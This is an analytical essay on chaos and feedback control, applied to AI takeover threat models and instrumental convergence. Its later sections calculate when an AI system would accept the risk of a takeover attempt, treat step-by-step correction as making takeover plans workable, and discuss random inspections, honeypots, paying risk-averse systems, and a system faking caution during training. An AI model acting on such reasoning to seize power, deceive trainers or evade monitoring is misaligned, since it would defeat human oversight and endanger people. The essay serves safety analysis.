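The hope of controlling what one cannot predict goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann, who built an early computer in Princeton and used it to study the weather. The evidence for his view is a recollection by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who heard him lecture in about 1950 and summed up the idea as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* points out that these words are Dyson's description, though people often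 quote them as von Neumann's own. Dyson used different words when he told the story again.

In Dyson's account, a computer would divide the atmosphere into stable and unstable regions. Aircraft would then release smoke where a small change would have the most effect, and the smoke would change the temperature by absorbing sunlight. Cooling the right patch of air early enough could stop a hurricane from forming. Von Neumann expected this to be routine in the 1960s.

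Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong because von Neumann did not know about chaos. A small push usually moves a chaotic system from one unpredictable motion into another that is just as unpredictable. This is a good objection to relying on a single push, but it does not rule out a series of pushes, each responding to a new measurement.

### Feedback and the data-rate theorem

Engineers call this method feedback: repeatedly measuring a system and correcting it, instead of planning its whole course in advance. The simplest unstable system to study is

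x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

Here x(t) is how far the system is at step t from where the agent wants it, and u(t) is the agent's push. If the agent does nothing, a deviation is multiplied by the growth factor a at each step. With a = 5, deviations grow as fast as they do in Heninger's game. An agent that could measure x(t) exactly would push by −5x(t), and the deviation would be zero at the next step.

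An agent with an imperfect measurement cancels the deviation it measured, but the measurement error remains. If that error is at most 0.1 mm, it grows to at most 0.5 mm by the next bounce. The agent then measures and corrects again, so the deviation never exceeds 0.5 mm. Without corrections, a forecast from the same measurement could be off by as much as 6 cm after four bounces.

As Branwen claimed, speed and precision can substitute for each other here, but the trade-off is steep. The table gives the largest measurement error at which the agent can still keep the deviation within 0.5 mm.

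| Bounces between corrections | Largest tolerable measurement error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 mm |
| 2 | 0.02 mm |
| 3 | 0.004 mm |
| 6 | 0.00003 mm |
| 12 | 1/50 of the width of an atom |

Stronger pushes can make up for some delay in correcting the ball's path. An agent that measures to within 0.1 mm but corrects only every second bounce has to tolerate deviations of up to 2.5 mm, and its pushes must be about five times as strong as if it corrected every bounce. But if the agent can move the ball by at most 2 cm per bounce, it cannot recover from a deviation of more than 5 mm, because each bounce then adds more to the deviation than a push can remove.

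The data-rate theorem gives the least information that feedback requires. Suppose the agent knows that x lies somewhere in an interval and receives R bits of measurement per step. With R bits it can tell which of 2ᴿ equal pieces of the interval contains x, and it pushes so as to center that piece on the target. Over the same step, the piece grows by a factor of |a|. The width of the interval therefore changes at each step by a factor of

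|a| / 2ᴿ

The agent can shrink the interval only if R is greater than log₂|a|, which is about 2.3 bits for fivefold growth. The interval grows by a quarter at each step with two bits per step, but shrinks to five eighths of its width with three. Alternating between two and three bits also works, because the interval shrinks to 25/32 of its width every two steps.

Most systems can deviate in more than one direction. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) explains that the critical rate depends only on the product of the growth factors in the unstable directions, where deviations grow by themselves. If deviations grow fivefold per step in one direction and twofold in another, the controller needs more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per step.

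The agent does not have to know how fast deviations will grow. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy that works with a finite number of bits even if the growth factor is random and has no upper limit. Unreliable measurements are a more serious problem. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* considers an agent that receives measurements through a noisy channel and can never be certain that a message arrived correctly. At best, the deviations then follow a power law, so the agent cannot avoid occasional very large ones.

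The theorem also helps explain why feedback can succeed where forecasting fails. Because errors grow fivefold at each bounce, the agent loses about 2.3 bits of knowledge each time. To forecast 12 bounces, it needs about 28 bits at launch, which means measuring to one part in 244 million. Controlling 12 bounces takes about the same total, but the agent can collect the bits a few at a time. A forecast of 1,200 bounces would take nearly 2,800 bits at launch, far more than any measurement could supply, while control would still take only slightly more than 2.3 bits per bounce.

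### Controlling chaos with small pushes

In the simple equation, a deviation that the agent fails to correct grows forever, but chaotic systems usually stay within bounds and keep returning to the same regions. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, which are paths that repeat exactly. These orbits are unstable, so the system never settles on one on its own, but it eventually passes close to each one. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke proposed a control method that uses this behavior. The agent picks an orbit it likes, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes a small adjustment in every cycle to stop the system from drifting away.

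A standard model of an animal population shows how this works:

x(t+1) = r·x(t)·(1 − x(t))

Here x is the population as a share of its largest possible size, and r is its growth rate. The population is chaotic at r = 3.9. If x is exactly at its balance point of about 0.744, it stays there, but a small deviation nearly doubles at each step. An agent that can change r by at most 0.05, a little more than 1%, can cancel a deviation of up to 0.005. It therefore waits until x comes within 0.005 of the balance point, which typically takes about a hundred steps, and can then hold the population there with tiny adjustments. If it could change r by only a tenth as much, it would have to wait about ten times as long.

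The same agent could instead hold the population in a cycle that alternates between 0.36 and 0.90, or in one of many longer cycles. It would have far less influence over a stable population. At r = 2.9 the population settles at 0.655 by itself, and raising r by 0.05 moves that level by only about 0.006. So the agent has more power over the chaotic population, as long as it can keep measuring and adjusting. Without that feedback, it could not predict or control the chaotic population, though it could still predict the stable one.

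The weather is much harder to control than this population because the atmosphere has vast numbers of variables to measure and directions in which errors grow, while the population has one of each. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) also cautions that in nonlinear systems, which include all chaotic ones, holding the system at a point is a fundamentally different problem from keeping it within a region or stabilizing it from any starting state. The simple data-rate formula is therefore not enough to determine how much information weather control would need. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day.

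An agent that wanted to steer a storm would also need a model that correctly predicts how small disturbances grow. Branwen pointed out that neural networks are good at predicting chaotic systems. But Eos' *AI meets its match the butterfly effect* reports that Selz and Craig found that AI weather forecasting failed to capture how tiny fluctuations grow. A model with this fault could forecast the coming week well and still be a poor guide to where the aircraft should release their smoke.

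Chaos theory in general has led to few practical uses. In *Quick look applications of chaos theory*, Van Nostrand and Altair checked several commonly cited applications and found that most never came into wide use.

### How far ahead an adaptable agent needs to see

Frequent correction also reduces the need for long forecasts when an agent cannot push the world at all and can only adapt to it. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, model an agent that chooses a number X in each period. The best choice for that period is θ, which the agent cannot influence. The agent loses more the further X is from θ, and it also pays for changing X:

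loss = ½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)²

A large α means a large penalty for changing course. The penalty grows with the square of the change, so one sudden change is penalized more than several gradual ones that add up to the same amount. This gives the agent some reason to look ahead. In every period it receives new forecasts of θ for all future periods.

The agent's best choice is a weighted average of its previous X and its expectations for each period, with less weight on more distant periods. Suppose the agent values each period's result at 95% of the one before, and α = 3, which Millner and Heyen describe as fairly large. Their formula then gives a weight of 0.19 to the current period, 0.11 to the next, 0.017 to the period four steps ahead, and less than 0.0005 to the period ten steps ahead.

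To compare the value of different forecasts, Millner and Heyen let the agent divide a fixed amount of precision among them. The agent puts most of this precision into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into anything beyond ten, even if changing course is very expensive. This is because short forecasts can replace long ones. A period ten steps away now will be one step away later, and the agent will get a new forecast of it then. When they ignore this and value a slight improvement in each forecast separately, long forecasts often look more valuable, because the distant future is more uncertain.

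Their result does not apply to decisions that an agent can make only once. The American Economic Association's summary *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who cannot switch crops a couple of months after planting and so need reliable information at the start of the season.

Branwen cited the model to support the claim that agents with more control over outcomes need accurate long-range forecasts less. The model supports only part of that claim, because its agent controls only its own choices. Millner and Heyen say that their lessons apply less to large entities whose actions strongly affect the uncertainties around them, and a very powerful AI system would be such an entity.

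### Where the ceiling applies

Both sides of the pinball dispute cite how experts play. Heninger says professionals catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. Heninger takes this as evidence of the ceiling, because players improve by avoiding chaos instead of mastering it. Branwen replies that control usually means avoiding situations that would require genius.

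Branwen is right about what this means for skill. In the three-disk game the player acts only once, so no one could keep the ball between the disks for long. In the real game the player acts every time the ball comes back. If each shot has a 1% chance of losing the ball, the ball lasts 100 shots on average, and a player who halves that risk doubles the average to 200. Halving the initial error in the three-disk game adds less than half a bounce. Extra skill therefore helps a lot when the player can correct the ball's path, and hardly at all when the player cannot.

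AI Impacts concedes that people can sometimes engineer the chaos out of a system or choose which chaotic pattern will occur, so not every chaotic system is unpredictable. It also notes that many important systems have so many variables that it is hard to prove whether they are chaotic.

Heninger is right that experts depend on predictability. They need to know where the ball will go on the next shot, but not where it will be a hundred shots later. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent being that makes plans has a bias towards reducing chaos, and that this may be an example of instrumental convergence. Unlike the wish to save computation, this reason to simplify the world would remain however much computing power the agent had.

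The strength of the bias should depend on how well the agent can use feedback. An agent that measures and corrects quickly may prefer the chaotic population to the stable one, because it can choose among more outcomes. An agent that reacts slowly, or that expects to lose contact with the system, has more reason to remove the instability. Branwen's example of a very crude controller does this without feedback. A rigid pendulum will balance upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. The vibration itself makes the upright position stable, so nobody has to measure where the pendulum is. In the simple equation, an agent that reduced the growth factor from 5 to 2 would cut the information it needed from 2.3 bits per step to 1. With a growth factor below 1, it would need none.

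Engineers often remove instability too. AI Impacts notes that they usually try to keep fluids flowing smoothly, and that city planners do the same for traffic. But engineers also use chaos where it helps, such as when mixing liquids, and dice work because nobody can predict how they will land.

### Takeover plans with and without correction

AI Impacts applies its argument to a story people sometimes tell about a superintelligent AI. In the story, the AI makes a remark to its guard, who then speaks to someone else in a slightly different tone of voice. This starts a chain of events that nobody but the AI could foresee and that ends with tiny factories capable of killing everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to predict every link in the chain before making the remark, and chaos would make at least one link unpredictable. AI Impacts adds that many people's reasons for worrying about AI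 do not depend on this story.

The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom do not depend on long-range prediction. They concern means such as computers, money and survival, which an agent can pursue one step at a time while watching the results. An AI system that breaks into one computer after another, or persuades someone over many conversations, also gets feedback as it goes. It has to predict only as far as its next chance to correct course, so chaos sets no obvious limit on such plans.

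Chaos may still make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts argues that parts of the brain are chaotic, and that even a copy of those parts as accurate as physics allows would stop matching the original in about a second. An AI system therefore could not find the perfect thing to say by testing every remark on a simulated copy of its listener. But AI Impacts accepts that much human behavior is predictable, and human manipulators manage without a simulation by watching how the other person reacts and adjusting.

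AI Impacts also discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people aided by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligent one. AI Impacts finds this unlikely, since intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos, and the data could reflect a trade-off between intelligence and other useful skills, such as charisma. A chief executive's work also allows frequent correction, so an AI system that made slightly better short-term decisions could build a large lead over several years.

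Some takeover plans would allow less correction than others. If an AI system has to act in secret, checking on its results may give it away. If people would shut it down after a failed attempt, it gets only one try at the decisive step, with less chance to correct mistakes. The preparations could still involve plenty of feedback, and the system could use them to make that step as predictable as possible.

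People would make corrections too. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that controllers with tighter feedback loops can cancel an intruder's small push even if they are much less intelligent than the intruder. In the simple equation, a defender who measures to within 0.1 mm at every step keeps the deviation within 0.5 mm. If an intruder adds a push of 0.01 mm at each step, the limit rises only to 0.51 mm. Small pushes then lose their leverage, so the intruder has to either push harder than the defender can or disable the defender.

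The commenter also noted that steering a chaotic system takes ongoing intervention, so an agent that loses its connection to the system can no longer control it. Developers could therefore weaken an AI's control over unstable processes by limiting what it can observe or how often it can act. These limits would not undo the AI's influence over anything it had already made stable.

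## Whether trying to gain control makes the future less certain

An agent with complete control over an outcome can predict it, because it can bring about the outcome it chooses. Trying to gain that control can make the future less certain, though, because the attempt may fail. Suppose an AI system is certain to spend the next year sorting invoices unless it attempts a takeover. The attempt has a 70% chance of success, after which the system would carry out a plan it has already made, and a 30% chance of ending in shutdown. Choosing the attempt raises the system's uncertainty about the year from 0 bits to 0.88, and the uncertainty returns to zero if the takeover succeeds.

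The same attempt could also make the future more certain. If the developers were equally likely to give the system any of eight jobs, it would start with 3 bits of uncertainty, and choosing the attempt would cut that to 0.88 bits. So an attempt makes the agent's future less certain only if its result is harder to foresee than what would happen without it. Gallow argues that even if history would be more predictable without people, a plan to eliminate them might leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how they responded.

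Success may also bring new uncertainty if, as Sotala warned, destructive acts replace well-studied conditions with unstudied ones. In *Simplifying the environment*, Sotala also suggests that the world is so complicated that even a superintelligence would struggle to make a takeover plan reliable. For example, a plan with 20 independent steps that each work 95% of the time succeeds only 36% of the time. If the agent could notice each failed step and retry it once, the plan would succeed 95% of the time.

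### Having power and seeking it

Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. Gallow notes that when people say an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain power, as they often do, they can mean either that having power would be useful to the system or that pursuing it would be rational. Only the second claim helps predict what the system will do. Even having more options can be a disadvantage, since the agent must spend effort comparing them and others may resent the agent for having them.

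Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could gain power with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so they are assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about downsides such as lost time, which matter only to an agent that would rather spend the time on something else. His answer works less well for the risk of failure, which depends on the agent's abilities as well as its goals. A more capable agent will usually fail less often, whatever it wants.

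### Two biases in longer decisions

Gallow found that when an agent makes a single choice between two acts, random goals are equally likely to favor either, but that among three or more, they are more likely to favor acts that leave less to chance. To extend these results to a series of choices, he distinguishes two kinds of agent. A resolute agent picks the best contingency plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose at each later stage and picks its first step accordingly. A resolute agent makes only one choice, which is between plans, so the earlier results apply to whole plans.

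In one of his examples, an agent can each day either take the prize on offer, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. If there are ten prizes and no outcomes are random, nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A randomly chosen goal is equally likely to favor any of the plans, so a resolute agent waits on the first day 90% of the time. A sophisticated agent does too, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

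Steps that open up more choices often make the results less certain. Gallow therefore describes two competing biases. An agent is more likely to take a step that leads to more choices, because more plans include that step. But these plans may leave more to chance, which makes the agent less likely to choose any one of them. Gallow says he has "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a long decision.

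In simple cases where the only alternative to a risky first step is a single safe plan, uncertainty can weaken the bias towards more choices but can't reverse it. In Gallow's model, any one plan that begins with the risky step, however much it leaves to chance, beats the safe plan half the time. Other plans that begin the same way can only make the agent more likely to take that step, so it does so at least half the time.

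If the safe step also leads to a choice, uncertainty can reverse the bias. Suppose the safe step leads to a choice between two certain prizes, and the risky step leads to a choice among three plans, each with a vast number of equally likely outcomes. Good and bad outcomes nearly cancel out in each risky plan, so all three are worth close to the average. The agent takes the safe step whenever at least one prize is better than average. This happens about 75% of the time, although counting plans would favor the risky step by three to two.

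### Russian roulette

Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards staying alive. An agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it chooses again. With at most ten rounds, ten of the eleven possible plans begin by playing. An agent that was equally likely to choose any plan would play at least once 91% of the time, although only taking the safe option at the start guarantees its survival.

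The agent is not quite equally likely to choose each plan, because playing leaves more to chance. Suppose the game has at most two rounds, and the agent's utilities for the five possible endings are independent and follow the same bell curve. The agent plays the first round 64% of the time, compared with 67% if every plan were equally likely. If each round had a 50% chance of death, it would still play 58% of the time.

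The agent plays so often partly because random goals are as likely to favor an ending in which it dies as one in which it lives. The safe option also ends the game, so staying alive brings no further choices here, whereas real agents can usually keep making choices for as long as they survive. If the safe option led to a choice between two prizes, and surviving a single round led to a choice between two others, the agent would take the safe option about 53% of the time. The original example supports Gallow's claim that the details of the decision matter, but is weak evidence against the view that agents will usually try to survive.

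### The objection about first steps

In the comments on *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gillen argued that Gallow's models include nothing like improving technology or gathering resources, which matter because they put an agent in a better position later. His point that most of the best plans might begin by improving technology, even if no single plan is favored, was part of this wider objection.

Gallow answered that he was proving results about every decision an agent could face, not modeling a particular one. He also said that, through the two competing biases, his account of sequential decisions covers early steps.

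Gillen then described a case in which neither bias applies. The world is deterministic, so no plan leaves anything to chance. Improving technology makes each later action ten times as strong but doesn't give the agent more actions to choose from. Gillen still expected most agents to improve their technology first.

Whether power-seeking agents would prefer a predictable world depends on how their goals treat similar outcomes. Suppose an agent can begin by either improving a machine or painting it. The agent then turns a dial nine times, left or right each time. Each turn moves the dial by one notch, or by ten if the agent improved the machine. Each first step leads to 512 possible plans.

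In Gallow's model, the utility of each complete history is independent of the others, so the agent improves the machine exactly half the time. But suppose the agent only wants the dial to end as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be anywhere within 90 notches of the start. It then improves the machine whenever the target is more than 9.5 notches away, which is 89% of the time. If most targets were closer than that, it would usually leave the machine as it is.

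Gallow's answers therefore address the objection that he ignored early steps, but they don't cover Gillen's revised case. When agents value similar results similarly, they can favor a step that extends the reach of their later actions, even if it adds no choices and doesn't make the future more predictable. This is a good reason to expect many agents to want better technology, but it is not evidence about whether they would risk a takeover to get it.

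### How much risk an attempt is worth

Tarsney considers an agent that can either keep its present position or risk a bad outcome for a chance at a more powerful position. If the new position gives more power in his stronger sense, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept a small enough risk.

The size of the acceptable risk depends on how well off the agent already is. Let v be the value of the agent's present position, V the value of success and w the value of failure. The attempt has a higher expected utility if

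chance of failure < (V − v)/(V − w)

Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.95 and failure is worth 0. An agent whose current position is worth 0.6 should attempt to gain power if the chance of failure is below about 37%. If its position is worth 0.9, the limit is about 5%. This fits Tarsney's view that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power had very serious drawbacks. A milder penalty for failure makes an attempt more attractive. If the agent with a position worth 0.6 would still have 0.5 after failing, it should make the attempt if the chance of failure is below about 78%.

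Tarsney suggests that one could calculate how many random agents would seek power when they would probably fail, by assuming that utilities are independent and uniform. Suppose success lets the agent bring about something worth close to 1, and f is the chance of failure. If the utilities of the present position and of failure are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the share of agents that make the attempt is 1 − f/2. If failure is the worst possible outcome for every agent, the share is 1 − f.

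| Chance of failure | Agents that try, if the value of failure is random | Agents that try, if failure is the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 55% | 10% |

When the value of failure is random, half of all agents prefer failing to their present position, so they would rather make even a hopeless attempt than stay as they are. But an AI system that has to stay switched on to achieve its goals would regard a failed takeover as close to the worst outcome, so the last column is the better guide for such systems.

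### How a longer time horizon changes the limit

An agent that cares more about the distant future has more to gain from lasting control. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI system that receives a reward r at each step for as long as it keeps running. It values each step's reward at a fraction γ of the one before, and people shut it down with probability s at each step. A takeover uses up one step and a further cost C, but removes the risk of shutdown for good. The two options are worth

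cooperating: r/(1 − γ(1 − s))

taking over: γr/(1 − γ) − C

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it can fail and leave the system with nothing, these values can serve as v and V in the threshold formula, with w = 0. The table shows the resulting thresholds for r = 1 and C = 0.

| Value of the next step's reward (γ) | Shutdown risk per step | Value of cooperating | Value of a successful takeover | Largest acceptable chance of failure |
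|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.2 | 9.0 | None |
| 0.95 | 1% | 16.8 | 19 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 91.0 | 999 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91.0 | 99 | 8% |

The most short-sighted system would refuse even a takeover that was certain to work, because it would lose more from the missed step than it would gain from lasting security. The most far-sighted one would accept up to a 91% chance of failure. Developers can also change the highest chance of failure the system would accept without changing its horizon. If γ is 0.99, cutting the shutdown risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers this limit from 49% to 8%, though developers would then have to shut the system down less often.

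Saklakov argues that the system should take over either immediately or never, because nothing in the model changes over time. In practice, an AI system might expect its chances of success to improve. Suppose γ is 0.99, the shutdown risk is 1%, and a takeover has a 40% chance of failing now but only a 10% chance in ten steps. An immediate attempt is worth about 59, compared with 50 for cooperating forever and 82 for waiting ten steps before trying. A longer horizon can therefore make an agent willing to accept more risk and give it a reason to wait until the risk is smaller.

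### Whether risk-averse AI systems would accept payment

Risk aversion lowers the limit if the agent's present position is safer than the attempt. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources and paying them to cooperate. A system with goals its developers didn't intend might then prefer a fairly reliable payment to a risky takeover attempt.

The proposal uses the same kind of utility function as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 1 − e^(−0.01x), where x is the system's wealth in dollars. A sure $394 has a utility of 0.98, and no amount of money has a utility above 1. If the system can have $394 for certain and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of failure is below 2%. A risk-neutral system would value $394 at almost nothing compared with the universe, so it would attempt a takeover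 unless failure was nearly certain. If it had a 50% chance of success, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe to dissuade it.

The system may also doubt that people will pay. If it puts the chance of payment at P and the chance of a successful takeover at Q, the smallest payment that makes it cooperate is

100 × ln(P/(P − Q)) dollars

| Chance that takeover succeeds | Payment needed if people pay 51% of the time | Payment needed if people pay 90% of the time |
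|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22 | $12 |
| 50% | $394 | $82 |
| 80% | No payment is enough | $220 |
| 95% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

For a system that discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. Developers don't need to get the degree of risk aversion exactly right. A system 10,000 times less risk-averse would want about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be much less than its work was worth.

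Making the system too risk-averse can backfire, as a test question in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* illustrates. The question offers two gambles, which represent cooperating and stealing. Cooperating has an 82% chance of paying $749 and an 18% chance of paying nothing. Stealing pays $1,670 on average and has only a 14% chance of paying nothing, but one of its possible payoffs is just $10.50. A risk-neutral agent would steal because the average payoff is higher. An agent with the recommended degree of risk aversion would cooperate because it values $10.50 little more than nothing. But an agent ten times as risk-averse would steal, because it values even $10.50 much more than nothing, and stealing is less likely to pay nothing.

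A risk-averse system might also want to take over because control would make the future more predictable. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a system that cares about the number of paperclips in the world, which could depend heavily on unpredictable human choices. Only a successful takeover would protect it from that uncertainty. Suppose a takeover has a 50% chance of succeeding and producing 1,000 extra paperclips, while people honor their offer to pay the system for cooperating 51% of the time. Without the uncertainty about human choices, the system would cooperate for enough money to make 392.95 paperclips. However large that uncertainty was, it would raise the amount needed to at most 393.18 paperclips.

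The difference is so small because a failed takeover would leave the system exposed to the same uncertainty without any payment to soften it. With this utility function, an extra 393 paperclips make any very bad outcome about a fiftieth as bad. So in this model, wanting a predictable world gives the system almost no extra reason to attempt a takeover. This result depends on the payment remaining useful when things go badly.

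That condition matters more if the system fears a catastrophe that it could prevent by taking over. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives another example, in which there is a 20% chance of catastrophe unless a takeover succeeds. The chances of success and payment are the same as before, so attempting a takeover leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cooperating leaves a 20% chance, but in just over half of those cases the system has money to soften the damage. The chance of a catastrophe it can do nothing about is therefore 9.8%, slightly less than 10%, so it cooperates. If it could not spend the money during a catastrophe, it would attempt the takeover.

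It is also uncertain whether training can produce this kind of caution, because developers can't safely train AI systems on real opportunities to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make a small language model, Qwen3-8B, choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles, then tested it on gambles with astronomical stakes. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. This is encouraging evidence about how such a model chooses between gambles, but a more capable system might fake caution during training and act differently if it had a real chance to take over.

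Even a truly risk-averse system would attempt a takeover if it thought success was more likely than payment. Developers control most of what an AI system sees, so the system may have trouble telling a real offer of payment from a fake one. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that developers build trust by making public commitments and keeping a long record of actual payments. The paper says that payment may not restrain extremely powerful systems but should work better on earlier ones, which would have to consider that an apparent chance to take over might be a test.

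## What agents gain from predictable rivals and from being unpredictable themselves

An AI system that doubts whether people will keep their promises might try to do without people. When Gallow posted his draft *Instrumental Convergence?* online, a reader asked whether his results implied a bias towards eliminating other agents. Agents with random goals lean towards acts that leave less to chance, and people make the world harder to predict, so it seems that these agents should lean towards removing people.

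### Whether agents would remove people for being unpredictable

Gallow replied that any such bias would be small, so an agent would still be very unlikely to remove people. This is right about any single plan, but many different plans might involve removing people, just as many of Gillen's plans begin by improving technology. If 30 of an agent's 100 equally likely plans involved removing people, it would remove people 30% of the time, although each plan had only a 1% chance. Even a small chance of human extinction would matter a great deal, too.

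Gallow also doubts that a future without people would be more predictable. One commenter on the draft agreed that people often behave predictably, while the reader who had raised the question insisted that fewer agents would still mean a more predictable world. Both can be right, depending on what the agent wants to predict. Suppose engineers keep an electricity grid running on 99% of days, and without them it would run on only half. Suppose they also choose their lunch each day from four equally likely menus. Removing them would cut the total uncertainty from about 2.1 bits a day to 1 bit, but it would raise the uncertainty about the electricity from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. Gallow's model includes the lunches because it treats every detail of history as something the agent might care about, but an AI system that mainly wanted electricity would keep the engineers.

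His stronger point is that a plan to remove people would depend on how they responded. People may be less predictable than usual when something is trying to kill them. But this point applies less to an agent that could win whatever they did, or to one that cares about the distant future. Suppose that living with people adds 1 bit of uncertainty every year, while a war against them would add 20 bits once and nothing afterwards. The war would add more uncertainty over the next decade but less over the next century.

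Gallow's weakest reply is that other agents tend to force more decisions, so a future without people might contain fewer choices, and agents with random goals tend to favor steps that lead to more choices. But a forced decision can leave an agent worse off. A robber who demands a traveller's money or life adds a decision and takes away the option of keeping both. In Gallow's model, an agent choosing between a safe street with one outcome and the robber's street with two would pick the robber's street two thirds of the time. Real agents would avoid it, because both of its outcomes are the same walk with the loss of money or life. Whether people add to an agent's useful options depends on whether they mostly threaten or help it.

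### Why each side wants to predict the other

People also differ from most other sources of uncertainty because they can deliberately make themselves harder to predict. The game of matching pennies, in which two players secretly choose heads or tails, shows why they might. The first player wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player guesses the second's choice correctly 70% of the time, the second loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round on average. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average, however clever the opponent is, because any guess is right half the time.

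Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, meaning a choice among actions with fixed probabilities. The player can know its own moves in advance. For example, it could toss the coin a hundred times the night before and write down the results, and the opponent would still face one bit of uncertainty per round. In a conflict, each side gains by predicting the other and by being unpredictable to it.

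The best mixture can be uneven. Suppose an intruder will try to rob either a vault holding goods worth 3 or a storeroom holding goods worth 1, and a guard can watch only one of them. If the guard always watches the vault, the intruder takes the goods worth 1. If the guard watches each room half the time, the intruder tries the vault and gets 1.5 on average. If the guard watches the vault three quarters of the time, the intruder gets only 0.75 on average, whichever room they try.

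Partners both benefit from being predictable to each other. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if each knows the other will keep right. If each picked a side at random, they would collide half the time.

Developers can guard against an AI system they don't trust by inspecting its actions at random. If each action has a 10% chance of being inspected, a plan with 20 forbidden steps escapes notice only 12% of the time. If the inspections followed a fixed schedule that the system knew, it could take every step between them. In *Simplifying the environment*, Sotala suggests a related defense called "active honeypots", which would make the human response much harder to model. An AI system planning a takeover might have to disable them first, and doing so would expose it.

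### Power from controlling an uncertainty

Being hard to predict can also give people power over those who depend on them. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the sociologist Crozier studied two French public organizations, which he called the Clerical Agency and the Industrial Monopoly. Detailed rules fixed nearly everyone's tasks, and promotion depended on seniority and competitive examinations. Supervisors had little power over subordinates because they could not treat one differently from another. Subordinates had little to bargain with because the rules already determined what they would do.

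However, no set of rules could cover everything. Crozier concluded that when almost everything else is predictable, anyone who controls a remaining uncertainty has considerable power over the people it affects. He writes that in many French public agencies, some low-ranking employees had a decisive say in important matters because they happened to control such an uncertainty. Experts benefited most because nobody could prescribe their work in detail, and they became more independent as the organization regulated everything else more tightly.

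Suppose a factory earns $1,000 on any day when its machine, deliveries and electricity all work, and each works half the time, independently. A mechanic who can guarantee that the machine works raises the chance of a working day from 1/8 to 1/4, which is worth $125 a day. If the managers remove the other uncertainties by making deliveries and electricity completely reliable, the mechanic raises the chance from 1/2 to 1, which is worth $500 a day, four times as much.

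The mechanic has this power because the outcome is uncertain to the factory but depends on what the mechanic does. Similarly, the perfect lever's outcome is uncertain to everyone except the agent that sets it. The mechanic would have no such power over breakdowns that nobody could prevent.

An agent that wants power may therefore want to preserve some uncertainty. If an AI system ran a factory's machines in a way that nobody else understood, it would be in the mechanic's position, and clear documentation would reduce its power. It would also have reason to end uncertainties that people control, such as whether they will renew its access to computers.

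Crozier's evidence comes from only two organizations, and he warns that it is specifically French. He thought a cultural fear of depending on others helped explain why such organizations developed. But the factory calculation does not depend on French culture, so the same effect should appear wherever people can bargain over something that others need.

He also found that people kept some power even under very strict rules. An essay in La Vie des idées stresses his view that people reshape any formal organization they belong to and try to turn its rules to their advantage. French public employees have often gone on strike by following every rule to the letter, which slows the organization until it can barely function. An AI system that governed people through detailed rules would still depend on their willingness to make the rules work.

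### When the weaker side wants more chance

AlphaGo gave up points for a safer win when it was ahead, because only winning counted. A side that is behind has reason to want more randomness, even if it has no control over the result. The table shows how much that side can gain from this when the final margin follows a bell curve.

| Expected margin | Chance of winning (standard deviation 1) | Chance of winning (standard deviation 3) |
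|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 16% |
| −1 | 16% | 37% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 84% | 63% |

The weaker side would even accept a lower expected margin in exchange for more randomness. If raising the standard deviation to 3 also lowered its expected margin from −1 to −2, it would still win 25% of the time instead of 16%. Its chance of winning would fall back to 16% only at an expected margin of −3. But if the randomness is equally likely to help either side, the weaker side's chance of winning always stays below 50%.

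Sotala gives the example of Go players who deliberately complicate a game they are losing, hoping both to get lucky and that the opponent will misjudge the position. If the opponent copes worse with complexity, this raises the player's expected margin as well as the standard deviation. A player who raised the standard deviation to 3 and the expected margin from −1 to +0.5 would win 57% of the time.

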